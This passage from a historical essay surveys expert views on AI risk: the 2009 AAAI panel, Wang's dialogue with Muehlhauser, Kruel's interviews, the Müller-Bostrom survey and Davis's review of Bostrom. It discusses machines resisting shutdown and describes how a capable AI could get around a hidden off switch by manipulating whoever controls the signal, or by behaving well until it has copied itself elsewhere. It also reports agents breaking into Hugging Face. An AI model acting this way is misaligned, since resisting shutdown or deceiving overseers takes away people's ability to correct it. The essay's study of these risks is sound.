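Horvitz and Selman did not give that rationale or any probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "low likelihood" meant one chance in ten or one in a million. Their nearest thing to a reason is the remark about disappointing progress, which concerns when powerful AI will arrive, not what it will do. They attributed the fears to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists, and mentioned Kurzweil's hopes and films about rebellious robots. The group reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion, but the interim report does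 not answer Omohundro's argument that a machine with a harmless goal might resist shutdown.

The same group nevertheless recommended work that the Institute would have welcomed. Its members thought researchers should find better ways to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" that distinguished its different kinds, so that researchers could use technical work to assess how likely each was and what risks it carried.

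The other two groups dealt with nearer-term issues. One studied privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning and goals, and how people and software can hand control back and forth. Its members also imagined malicious software studying a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly doing serious damage. They knew of no such attack, but wanted defences ready before the first one. The other group discussed who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, and how people will respond to machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing.

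This part of the study has held up well, but the panel's decision to assign criminal misuse and loss of control to separate groups has aged less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did the kind of damage that one group had feared from hostile people, though no hostile person had sent them.

The panel also struggled to reassure the public. Several members presented its work on 15 July 2009 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in a session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later the *New York Times* ran a story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". The panel's longer-lasting result was the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz traced back to the panel in Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

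Some researchers were less comfortable than the panel. The AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers admitted that on some days the technologies he worked with scared "the daylights" out of him. In *What about the Singularity?*, Kuipers (2006) imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI one Friday at noon and going off to celebrate, leaving the computers on. If the machine thought a million times faster than a person, it would have had the equivalent of more than 8,200 years to itself by Monday noon. He guessed that it would have gone mad from boredom, so he did not worry much. But if it had found ways to amuse itself, he thought it might do anything, including destroy humanity by accident.

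### Pei Wang and the safe baby

Pei Wang of Temple University, who was building an AGI system called NARS, explained his disagreement with Muehlhauser in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). The dialogue started from a list of statements that Goertzel had already accepted, including that AGI was likely this century and that it might destroy humanity. Wang agreed with them, depending on what "AGI" meant, but rejected Muehlhauser's conclusion that people should speed up safety research and slow down research on making AI more capable.

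Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a mind never has enough time or information to find the best action, so it relies on what it has learned. By this definition AIXI, the formal ideal that Karnofsky had borrowed for his tool, is not intelligent, because it doesn't need to learn efficiently or act quickly. Wang thought most of the Institute's conclusions were about machines like AIXI, which he believed nobody would ever build.

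He concluded from this that an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its experience, and that these do not follow logically from the goals it started with. For example, a household robot might begin with the goal of keeping the floor clean, learn that visitors bring in mud, and acquire the goal of discouraging visitors. It might still pursue that goal after its owner has moved to a flat where the floor doesn't need cleaning. The designer never wrote this second goal, and to control it he would have to control everything that happened to the robot.

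Wang expected a friendly AI to come mainly from education. He compared the demand for a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He also doubted that people could agree on what goals to give a machine, and pointed out that even a machine with the right goals may do harm out of ignorance in a new situation. He thought research on capability had to come first because people would learn how to educate AGIs mostly by interacting with baby ones, much as parents learn to bring up children.

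Muehlhauser replied that a system will revise its instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means to something else, whenever it learns more, but has a reason to protect its final goals, as Omohundro had argued. He said that a superintelligence whose only final goal was to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes would very probably finish it. He also asked whether Wang thought more research always made people safer, and mentioned the scientists who were making bird flu more dangerous to humans.

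Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed mainly about whether a learning machine has final goals in Muehlhauser's sense. Wang, who was describing a system he was trying to build, denied that the initial goals would always dominate. Muehlhauser's reasoning holds for an agent that already knows its final goals and can protect them, but it does not show that learning produces such agents.

But if Wang was right, his readers had more reason to worry. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that Wang had argued against funding safety research because nobody can guarantee safety, but had given no argument against slowing down AGI. The commenter added that people are not very good at educating children, and that a machine would lack the physical limits and familiar drives that make most adults predictable. Another commenter thought that children turn out average, and that an AI as good as the average person would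 be good enough. The next commenter asked how dangerous an average person would be with far more than human power.

Wang also explained why researchers like him had published so little criticism of Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI. The AGI community had ignored it, he wrote, "because people have not bothered to criticize it". Muehlhauser could therefore learn little from the lack of published criticism.

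### Kruel's interviews

In 2010, Alexander Kruel complained that the Institute gave no evidence for its probabilities. From 2011 to 2013, he emailed questions to experts and published their answers, according to Gyrodiot (2020) in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. The complete list in *Interview series on risks from AI* has 36 names, including Pei Wang, Richard Loosemore, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

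Kruel first asked for the years by which human-level AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. He then asked how likely human extinction was as a result of "badly done" AI, by which he meant a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. He also asked how fast such a machine might improve itself and whether people should work out how to make it provably friendly before building it. Seven researchers answered in the first two rounds, which he posted under his LessWrong name, XiXiDu.

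| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Extinction from badly done AI | Vastly superhuman within five years of human level | Solve friendliness first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brandon Rohrer | 2052 | Under 1% | Under 1% | No extra money needed |
| Tim Finin | In 100 years | 0.1% | 1% | No |
| Pat Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero | No |
| Nils Nilsson | 2050 | 0.01% this century | 90% | Start now and spend more as AGI gets closer |
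| David Plaisted | No idea | Expected safeguards | "A far out possibility" | Build in some ethical system |
| Peter Bentley | Depends on the measure | Extremely unlikely | "It won't happen" | Intelligent computers will be friendly |
| Hector Levesque | No idea | Low | "Good" | Watch for risks, as with any technology |

Everyone who gave a probability of extinction put it below 1%, but their estimates of the chance of a jump to vastly superhuman ability within five years ranged from zero to 90%. Hanson had rejected the Institute's conclusion because he did not believe in a sudden jump, but Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, rejected it even though he believed in one.

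Nilsson's estimates in XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* seem hard to reconcile. He gave a 90% chance that AI would do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2100, and a 90% chance that it would become massively superhuman within five years of that. Together, these imply about an 80% chance of superintelligence this century (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). If the total risk of extinction is only 0.01%, the risk once a superintelligence exists is about one in 8,000. He may have expected people to solve the safety problem in time, since he wanted work on it to begin at once. But the question was about an AI that nobody had proved safe, and he did not explain why such a machine would be so unlikely to cause extinction.

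Pat Hayes gave more of an argument than the others. He thought it a mistake to speak of "human-level" intelligence, as if intelligence had a single level that could rise and fall, because machines already surpassed people at some things and lagged far behind at others. He denied that a machine could make itself more intelligent by learning, because learning makes a person better informed but not cleverer. He also saw no reason for a machine to have any "lust for power or political ambitions" unless somebody deliberately built one that did. He pictured a superintelligence as an unworldly boffin who answers people's questions and otherwise wants only to be left alone to think.

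Hayes was right that ambition does not come with intelligence, but his boffin is a poor example. Readers gave the Institute's usual answer, that a machine whose goal is to think can use more computers, whatever it feels. Hayes also had to assume that the boffin had no means of changing the world. Its safety depends mostly on that assumption, which is no longer true of AI agents that people connect to the internet.

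William Uther came much closer to the Institute's view of the danger. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* he expected problems "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", referring to the story of an enchanted broom that keeps fetching water until the house floods. A reader agreed but complained that Uther seemed to think he was correcting the Institute. Kruel also interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. One LessWrong reader said Legg ranked unfriendly AI first among threats to human existence, and was troubled that he was still cheering on progress toward AGI.

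The list was not a fair sample, because Kruel had no fixed method of choosing people. He wrote to highly cited researchers, people he found by searching for certain terms, and people his readers suggested. In the first round alone, eleven experts declined to answer or would not let him publish their names. One said he was a roboticist, not a futurist. Another worked for a company that forbade such interviews. A third called speculation about AI a waste of time until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein made a breakthrough, and expected machines meanwhile to become good at predicting which films people would like.

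Kruel's readers also suspected that the experts were answering as they would answer a journalist. Researchers who depend on grants have a reason to reassure the public, whatever they think privately. One of the eleven experts admitted that he might be "more forthcoming" in private in a bar.

People in the later rounds gave very different dates for when AI would have an even chance of being roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Kevin Korb said 2200, while Loosemore said 2020 and put the chance at 90% by 2025. Loosemore, who was among the most confident that such machines were close, was also among the most certain that the Institute was wrong about them.

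In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in the *New York Times* that people should study the dangers of a singularity. He granted that the human brain might be close to the best that is possible, or that nobody might work out how evolution built it, but he asked whether his readers would bet their grandchildren on either. Eyal Dechter, who was trying to write an AI algorithm with an evolutionary element, replied the same day in *Is AI scary?* (2013). He was "not remotely worried", and said that many months of toil on his algorithm had informed his pessimism about AI's prospects. His difficulties are some evidence that success was not close, but they are little guide to what researchers will manage in fifty years, and Price had asked about grandchildren.

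### A survey as a check

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wanted a better measure of expert opinion than a string of interviews, so they sent a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also estimated its long-run effect on humanity, if it existed, by dividing 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

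| Group | Replies | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

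The figure people usually quote from this survey, a 31% chance of a bad or catastrophic result, comes largely from people who already took the subject seriously. About two thirds of the replies came from participants in conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most-cited authors, who gave 21%, are a better comparison for the AAAI panel.

Only 29 of those hundred authors replied, and the rest may have been less worried. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had spoken at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether the people who had not replied were less worried, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them, but only three responded, too few to show anything. Even if all 71 had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the average for the hundred would be about 2% (0.29 × 8%), twenty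 times Finin's figure and far above Nilsson's.

The averages are means, so a few alarmed respondents can raise them a good deal. For example, the average would be 8% if three respondents wrote 77% and 26 wrote zero. The questionnaire also did not mention machines that escape control, so a respondent who feared war or mass unemployment could have answered "bad" too. Although the survey does not show that leading researchers accepted the adversary framing, it does show that the panel's "overall comfort" poorly described those who replied.

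AI researchers agreed more with Hanson than with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level. The most-cited authors gave a median 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of matching them, and a 50% chance that they would do so within thirty years.

The split was also much older than the Institute. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973. Asked about the risk that machines would take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

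### Ernest Davis on Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the argument harder to ignore, and in October 2014 the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed the book in detail. He liked its account of how machines might come to surpass people but objected to the chapters on the danger and what to do about it.

Davis thought Bostrom relied on treating intelligence as a single quantity, and that without this assumption there was much less reason to expect a rapid rise from human to superhuman ability. This develops Hayes's remark about the sea. Bostrom had rejected any such scale, writing that nobody would know what an AI with an IQ of 6,455 could do. But he also wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement, and that equation is hard to read without imagining a single number going up. If there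 are many abilities, each with its own difficulty, some will improve quickly while others stall. If the slow ones are needed for further progress, they may hold back the whole process.

He also argued that speed by itself adds little, because a slower machine can do everything that one ten times as fast can if people are willing to wait. That is true of what the machines can compute, but not of any contest between them, since a firm whose staff worked ten times as fast as everyone else's would not have to wait for its competitors to catch up.

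Davis proposed an off switch that the machine could not reach, such as a hidden device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. Omohundro's chess robot could not block a switch like that. A cleverer machine would leave the switch alone and manipulate whoever controls the signal, or behave well until it had copies of itself elsewhere. Davis's switch is still worth having because it would stop any machine that had not thought of these workarounds.

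Bostrom had worried about how to describe human morality to a machine and how to improve on it. Davis thought that trying to improve on it was unnecessary and very dangerous. He suggested choosing a number of admirable people who have died and telling the machine, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of."

The rule has the merit of only forbidding actions, so a machine that does nothing will always satisfy it. It also has gaps, since the admirable dead had no opinion about editing a copied mind, and few of them would have seriously disapproved of a machine that built a second machine with a slightly looser rule. In 2014 no program could have worked out what the dead would have thought. Language models can now make a reasonable guess, but Davis's rule assumes that the machine will obey it.

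Davis accepted that a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence with no moral sense and with control of its own off switch, and he did not object to restrictions. He disagreed with Bostrom largely about whether sensible engineers would make that mistake.

### From comfort to warnings

In May 2023 some 300 experts signed a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That summer Tom Dietterich and Sarit Kraus joined a conversation about such letters in AIhub's *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse* (2023). Both had served on the Asilomar panel, which in 2009 had wanted to turn public attention away from the subject. In Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), Brooke Borel recalled that even five years earlier some people working with AI would have scoffed at the idea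 that it was dangerous.

Yoshua Bengio became one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI. He told Canadian members of parliament, in a hearing published on openparliament.ca, that AI researchers disagreed about the possible futures, some of them wonderful and some terrible. He thought public policy should ensure that the catastrophic ones were avoided, including "creating monsters that could turn against humans". His reasoning does not require AI to hate humans, although that phrase suggests it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he argued that risk grows as a system becomes more intelligent across more domains. He invited other experts to estimate the chance of each event in a sequence that could end in catastrophe, which is close to the list of premises that Kruel had asked the Institute for.

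Experts probably changed both what they believed and what they were willing to say in public. Ten years before the statement, the most-cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom anonymously had already given an 8% chance of catastrophe. The evidence had also changed. Slow progress was the only reassurance the panel had offered, and anyone who relied on it had good reason to reconsider once language models improved so quickly. However, a list of signatures is no better as a sample than Kruel's interviews, because the people who sign are the ones who agree.

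*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 specialists in AI safety. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours, the view that the Institute had defended. But the interviewer met more opposition to that view than he had expected, and found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might think.

Present-day dissenters, such as Goertzel and the three researchers at Mechanize, give much fuller reasons than Hayes or Dechter did. They can point to how real systems behave and argue about how training shapes goals, and their opponents use evidence from the same systems in reply.
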